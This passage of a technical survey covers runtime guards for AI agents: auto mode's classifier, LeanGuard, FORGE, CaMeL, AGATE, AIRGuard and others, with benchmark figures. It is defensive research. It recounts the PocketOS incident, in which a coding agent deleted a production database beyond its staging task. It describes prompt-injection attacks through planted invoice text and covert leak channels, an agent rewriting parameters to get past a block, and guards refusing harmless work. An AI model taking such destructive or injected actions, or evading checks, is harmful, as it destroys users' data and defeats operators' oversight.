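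Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each of them ten times, and also tested OpenAI's Codex with Auto-review, its equivalent of auto mode:

| Agent | Successful attacks without a judge | Successful attacks with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09 percent on average | 0 |
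| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03 percent | 5.83 percent |

The zero is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because without auto mode the Claude models already resisted all but 0.09 percent of attempts, or about one in 1,100. The Codex results are better evidence that a judge can help, because many more attacks succeeded without Auto-review, and it stopped most of them.

The comparison between the two companies also has limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and supplied its own connection to the web browser, so the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

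### What Anthropic added later

Several later additions give the classifier facts that the call doesn't contain. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code now runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there are any. Before code leaves the computer, the classifier can check whether the destination is public, private or on the user's list of trusted places, since an upload that is routine in a private repository may be a leak in a public one. In both cases, the facts come from the surrounding software rather than the agent's account.

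Anthropic's *Permission modes* also lists `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for a project, among the classifier's inputs. A rule in that file against force-pushing therefore guides both the agent and the classifier.

If the classifier still can't determine what a command would do, a rule may require a clearer command. For example, an agent might propose to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, when nothing the classifier receives shows what the variable contains. The classifier blocks such a command by default. If the agent writes the actual path into the command, the classifier can judge the command by what it would delete.

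Other changes deal with consent. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier now distinguishes two kinds of blocking rule. A soft rule, such as the one against forced pushes, is lifted when the user's message specifically describes the action. A hard rule applies whatever the user writes, and the built-in one covers sending data to outside destinations. To do something that a hard rule forbids, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

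The documentation is also stricter about what counts as approval. "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block, because the user must also name the branch, and an approval normally covers one action. A user can set a limit during the conversation, such as "don't push". But the classifier finds that limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space.

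The model has to interpret the wording of even a hard rule. Consent cannot override a verdict under a hard rule, but the model can still fail to recognize that the rule covers an action. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs.

### The current default settings

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as an optional research preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments. It is now the mode in which most sessions start, unless the user or the organization has chosen another:

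| Kind of session | Starting mode |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor, on every plan, from version 2.1.283 | Auto |
| Automated runs with nobody present to answer questions, from version 2.1.302 | Manual |
| Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Manual |

In an automated run, manual mode denies any action that needs approval unless the operator has provided for it in advance, for example with a rule. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, which replaced the original Sonnet 4.6. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

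### Willison's objection

The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that a judge that blocks 89 percent of dangerous commands still allows 11 percent. Prompt injection worries him more than accidents do, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it. He would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

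The 11 percent matters more for attacks than for accidents. An overeager agent doesn't look for commands the classifier will miss, so a judge that catches most of its dangerous commands prevents most of the damage. An attacker can keep trying until something gets through, then use it against many people. Later in August, after a security researcher reported getting past auto mode, Willison (2026) concluded that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract attackers.

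Anthropic's documentation allows users to combine auto mode with a sandbox, which can keep a hijacked agent away from customer records even if the classifier makes a mistake. But if the agent's task is to delete old branches, the sandbox has to let it delete branches, and determining which ones it may delete requires a check that uses the user's request.

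## Effects the call does not show: deletions, scripts and the state of the system

A check that has access to the user's request can still misclassify an action if it lacks information about what the action will affect. One example is the deletion at Railway that Ernstberger recounts, of which both the customer and the hosting company published accounts.

### One call at Railway

The customer was PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It chose to delete a storage volume as a way to fix the credential problem in its staging task. The token it used came from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token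 to manage web domains, but it worked for every operation on the account. The agent sent Railway this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The instruction contained an operation and the ID of one volume. PocketOS lost its production database and access to the volume's backups within nine seconds. The newest copy it could restore was three months old, so Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

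The call left out three facts that determined how much damage it would do:

| Missing fact | Where a check could have found it |
|---|---|
| The volume held the production database | Railway's records of which service uses the volume |
| Its backups would go too | Railway's documentation |
| The deletion would take effect at once | The behaviour of Railway's programming interface (API) |

The volume belonged to production and the agent's task was in staging, so looking up the volume would have revealed a clear reason to refuse the call. A rule that holds every volume deletion for approval would also have stopped the call, without any lookup. But an approver who sees only `3d2c42fb-...` can't tell which database it is, so the lookup would still help.

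When Crane later asked the agent to explain, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This may be true, but the agent wrote it afterwards and on request, so it is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to do at the time.

The two companies disagree about the causes. Crane complains that nobody could limit what a Railway token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower tokens, some limited to a single environment, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Crane also writes that Railway kept the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, though Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway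 had recovered the data by 27 April, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Whether anyone could undo the deletion depended on how and when it was made. Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, while the API deleted it immediately. Railway added the same delay to the API after the incident, so an identical call a week later would have been easy to reverse. A customer who had lost data to a command inside the database later asked for the same kind of recovery in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards apply to the deletion of a whole volume.

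### The same call in a different state

An action's effect depends on its parameters and on the state of the system when it runs. Suppose that the bookkeeping agent proposes to pay 1,840 dollars to account 44710092 for the March invoice. The supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit, so the Cedar rule allows the payment. But the owner paid the same invoice by hand yesterday:

| State before the call | Verdict of the Cedar rule | Effect of the call |
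|---|---|---|
| Invoice unpaid | Allow | The firm settles its debt |
| Invoice paid yesterday | Allow | The firm pays twice |

Fatmi's fingerprints would stop the agent from sending one approved payment twice, but the owner's payment never went through the agent.

A better rule over the parameters can't fix this. He and Yu (2026) give a short proof in *Cognitive Admission Control*. A check that receives the same information in two states must return the same verdict in both, so if a condition that matters holds in only one of them, an "allow" can't establish that it holds. They point out that this is a limit on information rather than on rule languages. A check can read the missing fact before it decides, as auto mode now does when it runs `git status`.

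A model can also make this judgment, with mixed results. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test set in which every forbidden call uses a permitted tool, so a check has to examine the parameters, the resource or the state. Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt still made a forbidden call in 14.8 percent of the episodes designed to provoke one, and it refused 8.8 percent of harmless requests. The researchers also trained a smaller model as a separate guard, which received the policy, the request, the proposed call and the visible state. It let forbidden calls through in 8.2 percent of episodes and blocked something in 7.5 percent of harmless ones. The researchers note that ordinary code can do this job where somebody has encoded the rules and the facts are available before the call runs.

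### LeanGuard: rules that read the state

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a check of that kind, written in Lean 4, a programming language that also lets people write mathematical proofs for a computer to verify. Before each call, a component called the adapter takes a snapshot of the system that the tools act on and derives the facts needed to apply the rules. Text in a tool result never counts as evidence, so a planted note that the customer has approved a refund does not affect the check.

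LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation produces no error. A policy for the invoice payment could include these rules:

| Rule | Kind | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may use `send_money` | Permit | The tool's name |
| The call has every required field, in the right format | Requirement (schema rule) | The parameters |
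| The account belongs to the supplier on the invoice | Requirement (state predicate) | The parameters and the supplier directory |
| The invoice is unpaid | Requirement (state predicate) | The parameters and the payment records |

If the payment record is missing, LeanGuard treats this as an error and denies the call. A carelessly written program might instead treat the invoice as unpaid because it found no payment.

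It also records every allowed call before the tool runs. If the policy permits a payment only once and the bank's reply is lost, the record still shows that the payment may have been made, so the agent can't send it again. Other rules refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what each kind of rule means, then proved that the program that evaluates the rules matches this definition for every possible history. Lean checks these proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

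The proofs, like the mathematical checks on Cedar rules, can't show that the policy contains the right rules. A language-model tool drafted the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them by hand. The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the system's state accurately and that every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard. If the firm's payment records are a day behind, it can pay twice even though every proof holds.

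### What LeanGuard stopped

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One test, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The other, DTap, includes attacks on agents as well as ordinary tasks. LeanGuard sorted the calls it stopped as follows:

| Reason | Example | τ²-bench | DTap, harmless tasks | DTap, attacks |
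|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | A required field is missing | 551 | 3,684 | 14,207 |
| Conflict with the current state | Cancelling a flight that has departed | 157 | 1,994 | 949 |
| Missing or misplaced earlier step | Cancelling a flight before looking it up | 411 | 1,933 | 2,545 |
| No authority | Changing another customer's order | 572 | 9,431 | 14,688 |
| Prohibited by policy | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 | 347 | 1,254 |
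| Effect not fully modelled | Running a general shell command | 0 | 2,310 | 3,187 |
| Technical fault | The backend fails to respond | 72 | 77 | 311 |
| All stopped calls | | 1,702 | 15,291 | 24,461 |

A call can have several reasons, so the rows add up to more than the totals. The DTap columns leave out the medical tasks because LeanGuard refused to register patients there, which made most later calls fail.

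The row for conflicts with the current state understates how often applying a rule required reading the system's state. Deciding whether a customer owns an order also requires a lookup, and 268 of the τ²-bench calls without authority concerned something the customer didn't own.

The totals are less informative about how much harm LeanGuard prevented. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 τ²-bench episodes without a guard, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed something. Of 36 calls that conflicted with the system's state, 14 had taken effect. No forbidden call ran with LeanGuard, but this follows from the design, because the rules it enforces also define what is forbidden. A separate model judge that read the benchmark's full policy still flagged 6.5 percent of episodes, down from 9.7 percent without LeanGuard. Some of these flags were the judge's errors, and others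 were for breaking requirements that nobody had turned into rules, such as a limit on the total amount of extra phone data.

LeanGuard modestly reduced task completion on τ²-bench. Agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without it, 68.9 percent when it only refused calls, and 70.9 percent when it also reported which rule had failed and how to satisfy it. The researchers also used Lean to search for permitted versions of 252 calls refused because of their parameter values, and found one for 88 of them. Most of these versions sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran on recorded episodes, so no agent received its suggestions.

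On DTap, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, mainly because the researchers gave the agents permission only to read. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75 percent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. In finance, agents completed no harmless tasks. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's answer, for example a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

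### Stopping what the check can't model

If LeanGuard can't determine what a call would do, it stops the call. It did this 5,792 times on DTap, including the medical tasks. Of these calls, 2,728 were general shell commands, which can start almost any program. Another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price. Such an order doesn't contain a price, so nobody can calculate its cost from the parameters alone.

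Few tasks seem to have failed because of this caution. An unmodelled effect was the first obstacle in only 67 of the 1,918 harmless DTap cases that agents solved without LeanGuard but failed with it. The true number may be higher, since most of the other cases failed earlier for lack of permission and might have run into this obstacle later. Such a rule would hinder coding agents much more, because they do much of their work through shell commands.

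### When every possible outcome has to be acceptable

He and Yu define what it would mean for a proposed action to be safe when a check has only partial knowledge of the system:

`Safe(q, s) ⇔ for every y in Post(q, s): Invariant(y)`

Here q is the proposed action and s is the snapshot available to the check. Several real states may fit the same snapshot. Post(q, s) is the set of all states that q could produce from any of those real states, according to a declared model of how the system behaves. The invariant is a condition that must hold after the action. The proposal is unsafe if any state in Post(q, s) breaks the invariant, however unlikely that state is.

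For the March invoice, the invariant could be that the firm pays no more than 1,840 dollars in total. The bank may accept or reject the new payment, so the model includes both outcomes:

| What the check knows | Possible total already paid | Possible total afterwards | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger shows no payment, but may be a day behind | 0 or 1,840 | 0, 1,840 or 3,680 | No |
| The bank's current records show no payment | 0 | 0 or 1,840 | Yes |
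| The bank's current records show yesterday's payment | 1,840 | 1,840 or 3,680 | No |

The ledger may well be right, but it can't rule out the 3,680. The bank's records can, if they include every payment as soon as it's made.

*Cognitive Admission Control* uses a written policy rather than calculating all these outcomes before each call. The policy lists the evidence an action requires, including which sources count and how recent the evidence must be. The controller marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unresolved. With only the ledger, it would defer the payment and request the bank's records. If those showed yesterday's payment, it would deny the call.

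The definition covers only modelled outcomes, so a wrong model can make a harmful action look safe. Suppose the owner sometimes pays suppliers from a second bank account that the model omits. The first bank's records show no payment, every modelled outcome satisfies the invariant, and the supplier receives the money twice. Similarly, a model in which backups survive the deletion of their volume would have made the PocketOS call look recoverable.

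He and Yu acknowledge that real safety depends on assumptions that the controller can't verify. The evidence has to be true, the policy has to require enough of it, and the model has to include the system's actual state and behaviour. If the model doesn't support an action, they call for treating it as high-risk or referring it to a person. They also reject any contradictory snapshot that no real state could match, because it would leave no outcomes to examine and the formula would count any action as safe.

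The state can also change after the check, so their controller repeats some checks just before it sends the call. The owner could still pay the invoice a moment later. Closing this gap would require the bank to accept a conditional instruction, such as "pay only if nobody has paid this invoice number".

He and Yu tested a prototype on simulated database failovers, in which a backup database takes over from the main one. They used 13 scenarios with 30 variations each:

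| Check | Calls sent | Completed without harm | Harmful effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization and fixed constraints only | 390 | 180 | 180 |
| Authorization, plus a fresh reading of the state | 180 | 120 | 30 |
| *Cognitive Admission Control* | 150 | 120 | 0 |

Reading the state just before the call prevented 150 of the 180 harmful effects. The remaining 30 came from one scenario, in which three sources approved the action but all depended on the same faulty component. He and Yu built the scenarios around their own system's features and state that the results show no general advantage over a competent check of the current state.

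### What a script hides

Even a perfect snapshot doesn't help if the check can't tell what the action is. Suppose that an agent writes a script called `release.sh` that runs `git commit`, and later makes this call:

| Tool | Parameters |
|---|---|
| `run_command` | command: "bash release.sh" |

A rule that forbids `git commit` does not match a command that runs a script, even if the script makes a commit. A check could open the script and read it, but the script may start other programs, download more code or build a command from pieces. A check on tool calls cannot intervene once the tool starts running.

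Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, enforce rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Like AgentBouncer, ActPlane can therefore stop an operation after the tool has started. It compiles rules written in a small language and enforces them with eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. One of its rules reads:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
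```

One ActPlane rule blocks any attempt to commit code unless the tests have already run successfully. The rule applies to the agent's process and everything that process starts, so it covers `git commit` whether the agent runs it directly or through a script. An ordinary sandbox would return only a cryptic error code, but ActPlane returns a reason, such as a reminder to run the tests first.

Agents can write some of these rules themselves, since a project's instructions often leave out details that the agent has to find. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 popular coding projects and found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or restricted an action. They classified 29 percent as enforceable from a single event in the operating system and another 16 percent from a series of events. Another 38 percent depended on the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't inspect.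 Many statements also needed more context before anyone could enforce them, such as which command "run the tests" refers to.

An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones. ActPlane therefore gives priority to rules that a trusted process loads before the agent starts. The agent can add to these rules but never weaken them. Zheng and colleagues claim a security guarantee only for the preloaded rules. The agent's own rules help when it tries to comply but makes mistakes.

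On a benchmark that the researchers made themselves, based on their study of instruction files, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included prompt filters, text patterns applied to tool calls, and a version of kernel enforcement that gave the agent no feedback. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74 percent of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, using rules that an agent had written before the tasks began. It slowed agents' work by 1.9 percent and a demanding software build by up to 8.4 percent.

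A rule that names `git` also misses a custom program that does the same thing, although ActPlane can still observe that program's network connections. Like AgentBouncer, ActPlane can't determine what a request over such a connection will do, so it would not have recognized the PocketOS deletion if a Python script had sent the request.

### Comparing the declared effect with the actual one

A check can measure an action's effect instead of predicting it by recording the relevant state before and after the call, then comparing the difference with the declaration. Kovalenko and Redchych's footprints would suit this comparison. The example for `send_money` declares changes to the firm's balance and the recipient's account. If the bank also takes a 25-dollar fee, the comparison shows a third change, and the operator can correct the declaration.

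The tool's own reply is a poor substitute for this comparison. In He and Yu's simulations, a harmful failover could still return "success". Other calls completed but their replies never arrived, which can look like a failure to the agent. He and Yu therefore had a separate program copy the system's state before and after each call, and used the copies to count the harmful effects. Shang and colleagues ran calls in resettable test environments and used the recorded results to help label each call as permitted or forbidden. They note that a call can run successfully and still break the policy.

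Comparing a system's state before and after an action works well in a test environment, where an operator can find false declarations before an agent acts on anything real. In live use, it also works for reversible changes, such as a wrong ledger entry. But it only covers systems the operator can read, so a firm can compare its own bank balance before and after a payment but can't inspect its supplier's inbox.

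The comparison comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. After the PocketOS call, it would have shown that the production database and its backups were gone. Accordingly, Shang and colleagues count an attack in their tests as successful once a forbidden call has run, even if the guard blocks the next one.

A service can make more of its actions reversible by delaying their final effect. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion through the API, and it also delays the deletion of backups. If a comparison during that time showed that the agent had marked the wrong volume, PocketOS could undo the deletion. A bank could likewise hold an agent's payments until the next morning, giving the owner time to notice that the March invoice was already paid. The bank has to impose the delay, because nothing on the firm's own computer can recall money that has reached another account.

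## Harm in the order and origin of actions: policies over whole sequences

Even with an exact description of an action's effects, a check can miss a harm that depends on what came before the action. Two variations on the bookkeeping task show this.

Suppose the owner of a firm asks an agent to total the March wages and then confirm a payment to a supplier. The agent opens `payroll-march.xlsx` and later emails billing@supplier.example. The owner lets the agent read payroll files and email suppliers, so a check that judges each call separately allows both calls. But if the email includes anyone's salary, the firm has leaked it.

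In the other case, the agent pays account 9902-1187 because of a sentence planted in the supplier's PDF. The call doesn't record where the account number came from, and Claude Code's auto mode couldn't trace it either. A list of approved accounts would stop the payment, but the firm would then have to register every new supplier before paying the first invoice.

### A rule that remembers earlier steps

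Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function with four inputs:

`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

A is the agent, including facts such as its registered purpose. P is the path, the steps the agent has completed so far. s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organization's agents. The output is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. Like OAP's authorization function, π must be deterministic.

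Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. Instructions in the agent's prompt don't fit the definition, because they make a violation less likely but can't prevent one.

A path can contain thousands of steps, so Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few values and updating them after each step. The payroll rule needs only one, `payroll_read`, which starts as false:

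```
after each completed step:
    if the step read a payroll file, set payroll_read to true

before each proposed action:
    if payroll_read is true and the action sends data outside the firm, return 1
    otherwise, return 0
```

Here is how the rule treats four steps of the agent's work:

| Step | Proposed action | `payroll_read` before the step | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email the supplier that the invoice has arrived | false | 0 | Allow |
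| 2 | Read `payroll-march.xlsx` | false | 0 | Allow |
| 3 | Email the wage total to the owner | true | 0 | Allow |
| 4 | Email the supplier that the payment has gone out | true | 1 | Deny |

Steps 1 and 4 use the same tool and recipient, and the rule blocks step 4 only because the agent read the payroll file between them. The rule blocks the email even if it contains no salaries, so the owner would have to approve it or have the agent write to suppliers before opening the payroll file.

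A policy can also output a fraction. One of the paper's example policies scores an outside message by taking the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far and dividing it by the highest level on the scale. Payroll data at level 4 out of 5 would give a score of 0.8. The organization decides which scores lead to a denial or a question to a person.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

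`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)`

Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent and their outputs as real probabilities. The payroll rule avoids these problems because its output is always 0 or 1. The paper contains no experiments. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which sells software based on this framework. So far, Kyvvu treats policy outputs as severity scores because nobody has enough labelled data to calibrate them.

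### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies can be enforced by a monitor that can watch a single run of a program and stop it. Such a policy must forbid a bad event that the monitor can recognize from the steps so far and that no later step can put right. Computer scientists call such a policy a *safety property*.

The payroll rule is a safety property. The agent breaks it by sending an outside email after reading payroll, and the monitor can stop the agent just before it does so. "The agent eventually pays every invoice" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't paid yet might still pay later, so there is no point at which the monitor could step in.

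Information flow falls outside Schneider's class for another reason. Whether information has leaked depends on all the runs that could have happened, so a monitor can't determine it from the record of one run. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a certain employee earns more than 50,000 dollars. The agent reads the payroll file and emails "Let's meet at three" if the employee does and "Let's meet at four" if not. A monitor that watches one run finds only an email about a meeting. The email reveals the answer because the agent would have sent the other message if the salary had been on the other side of 50,000 dollars, but the monitor has no record of that run because it never took place.

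A monitor can still make the leak impossible by enforcing a stricter rule. The payroll rule would block both meeting emails, along with every harmless email the agent might send after opening the file. Systems that track provenance try to block less, and each has to decide which signs of dependence to count.

### Following a value back to its source

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language-model agents in a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A separate model reads untrusted content such as the invoice but can't call tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before every tool call. Text planted in the invoice can change the account number but can't add a step to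 the program. A rule for `send_money` can then block a payment to an account number that came from the invoice.

CaMeL requires developers to build the agent around this division. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead add a monitor called FORGE to an existing agent. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and it links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. For the planted account number, the graph would look like this:

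| Event | What happened | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | The owner asks the agent to pay the March invoice | |
| e2 | The agent calls `read_invoice` | e1 |
| e3 | The tool returns the invoice, including the planted sentence | e2 |
| e4 | The agent proposes to pay account 9902-1187 | e1, e2, e3 |

The rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that researchers originally developed for databases. Two of them mark every event that untrusted content may have influenced:

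```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. The second line refers back to itself, so the label passes along a chain of any length. Here, e3 is untrusted input, so e4 is tainted too. The calculation always finishes, even with long chains.

Denying every tainted payment would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the agent from paying any invoice it had read. FORGE's provenance policy therefore also checks the destination. In a slightly shortened form, with names that suit the payment:

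```
Deny(pay) :- IsSink(pay), Tainted(pay),
             DestValue(pay, account), not Anchored(account).
Anchored(account) :- UserRequest(r), contains_identifier(r, account).
Anchored(account) :- KnownDestination(account).
```

A *sink* is an action that sends something out, such as money or a message. The policy denies a tainted payment unless the account number appears in the user's request or on a list of known destinations. Account 9902-1187 appears in neither place, so FORGE blocks the payment. It allows a payment to 4471-0092 if the supplier directory contains that number, even though the agent copied it from the PDF. But it also blocks the first payment to a genuine new supplier whose account number appears only on the invoice, because the graph can show that the number came from the invoice but not whether the invoice is fraudulent.

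To prevent leaks, Palumbo and colleagues use a rule that denies an email to an outside recipient only if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted content. This blocks less ordinary work than the payroll rule does. But it wouldn't stop an agent that had read nothing untrusted from including salaries in such an email by mistake.

Like ActPlane, FORGE can require steps in a certain order. In a demonstration with the coding agent VS Code Copilot Chat, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until security scans had passed. A scan counted only for edits that came before it, so if the agent changed the code afterwards, it had to scan again before publishing.

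### What FORGE blocked

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times with each defence. In the results below, every version of the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack |
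|---|---|---|---|
| The reminder alone | 14.1 percent | 83.7 percent | 72.5 percent |
| A list of tools that a model chose for the task | 3.1 percent | 73.4 percent | 69.5 percent |
| FORGE, with labels on the whole context | 0.6 percent | 33.2 percent | 34.4 percent |
| FORGE, with provenance for each destination or target | 0.9 percent | 62.5 percent | 63.8 percent |

The policy in the third row comes from an earlier system called FIDES. It forbids any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content. Both policies ran on the same monitor, so the last two rows are a fair comparison. Checking individual values almost doubled the share of harmless tasks completed, while about the same number of attacks succeeded.

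The agent still completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks than it did with the reminder alone. The list of tools, a much cruder defence, reduced completed tasks by only half as much and let through about three attacks in a hundred. On these figures, an operator would prefer FORGE's policy only if they expected frequent or very damaging attacks.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the harmful call. If blocked attempts count as failed attacks, the attack success rate under the provenance policy falls to 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks caused harm through the text of the agent's answer, which FORGE did not check.

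Two smaller tests came out better. In one, a document instructed a GPT-4.1-mini agent to send secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a written warning against doing so, the agent leaked the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked them in none and still completed the harmless email task every time. In the other, five agents worked together on drug safety questions, and one of them needed a supervisor's approval before fetching drug labels. Without FORGE, it fetched them without approval 40 times in 15 trials. FORGE blocked every such attempt. The agent then obtained approval and tried again, and the system answered all 15 questions correctly. This test shows that a rule can cover several agents, but because the labels are public, it doesn't show that FORGE prevented any damage.

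Enforcement also helped with customer service tasks on τ²-bench, where FORGE applied the companies' business rules. Average success across three models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks, though one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The rules mostly caught mistakes that the agent could correct after reading why its action was denied. On AgentDojo, by contrast, an agent cannot correct the problem when its only source for an account number is an untrusted file.

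### Permission and origin as separate checks

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of who permitted an action from the question of where its data came from. Permission can come only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the host recorded. An approval covers one exact set of parameters and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. As with LeanGuard, planting a false note of approval has no effect.

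To trace data, AGATE stores fingerprints of short stretches of the text the agent reads, then searches for the same stretches in whatever an action would send out. In one example, an agent receives maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" from a file into an internet address record. The value is really a server's password, and whoever controls the address could read it there. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but AGATE can match the copied value with the file.

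Matching copied text avoids the assumption that everything the agent has read affects everything it does later. But matching fails if the agent changes the text. In one test, AGATE blocked a request to delete emails permanently, the agent rewrote the parameters, and its call then reached the simulated deletion tool. The two meeting emails would also get through, because neither contains any text from the payroll file.

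Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of attacks AGATE stops. They ran 12 business scenarios, such as refunds and mailbox maintenance, with three different settings and counted the refusals:

| Tools that the operator had declared | Refused for lack of permission | Refused because of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tools for every scenario | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Only the tools each scenario needed | 5 | 16 | 21 |
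| None | 11 | 8 | 19 |

The counts show which check was responsible for the refusals under each setting, but one scenario can produce several refusals, and a refusal doesn't mean that AGATE prevented an attack.

AGATE also interfered with harmless work, refusing at least one action in 6 of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios, for a total of eight refusals. In five of the refusals, the agent had good reason to reuse a file's contents, and two came from confusing files with similar names. Only one was a correct application of the rules. The study doesn't report how many of the six tasks failed as a result.

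*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes information from permission. It uses the term *authority confusion* for cases where an agent treats something it has read as permission to act. Each permission in the system specifies who issued it, which agent may use it, and which targets, kinds of action and period of time it covers. A webpage or tool result can't issue one. When the agent moves to a smaller step within a task, the permission can narrow but never widen.

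AIRGuard also keeps a record of earlier actions and looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server. For sensitive actions, it estimates risk based on their likely effects. This estimate can make the verdict stricter, but it can't authorize an action that lacks permission.

The tests used two sets of tasks, AgentTrap, which plants attacks in an agent's skills and helper files, and DTAP-150, which covers areas such as finance and law. Each has 50 harmless tasks. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

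| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap (91 attacks) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19, then 3 | 44, then 42 |
| AgentTrap (91 attacks) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33, then 5 | 44, then 42 |
| DTAP-150 (100 attacks) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18, then 6 | 47, then 38 |
| DTAP-150 (100 attacks) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7, then 1 | 45, then 36 |

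On AgentTrap, AIRGuard stopped many attacks with little loss of legitimate work. On DTAP-150 with Sonnet 4.6, it stopped six attacks and lost nine legitimate tasks. Two-thirds of the tasks in that test were attacks, a far larger share than most firms would face, so in ordinary use AIRGuard would lose more legitimate tasks for each attack it stopped.

With the same model on DTAP-150, the agent completed even fewer harmless tasks under two other defences. ARGUS, which checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each decision, also let only one attack succeed, but the agent completed just 28 of the 50 harmless tasks. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls, let seven attacks succeed, and the agent completed 21 harmless tasks.

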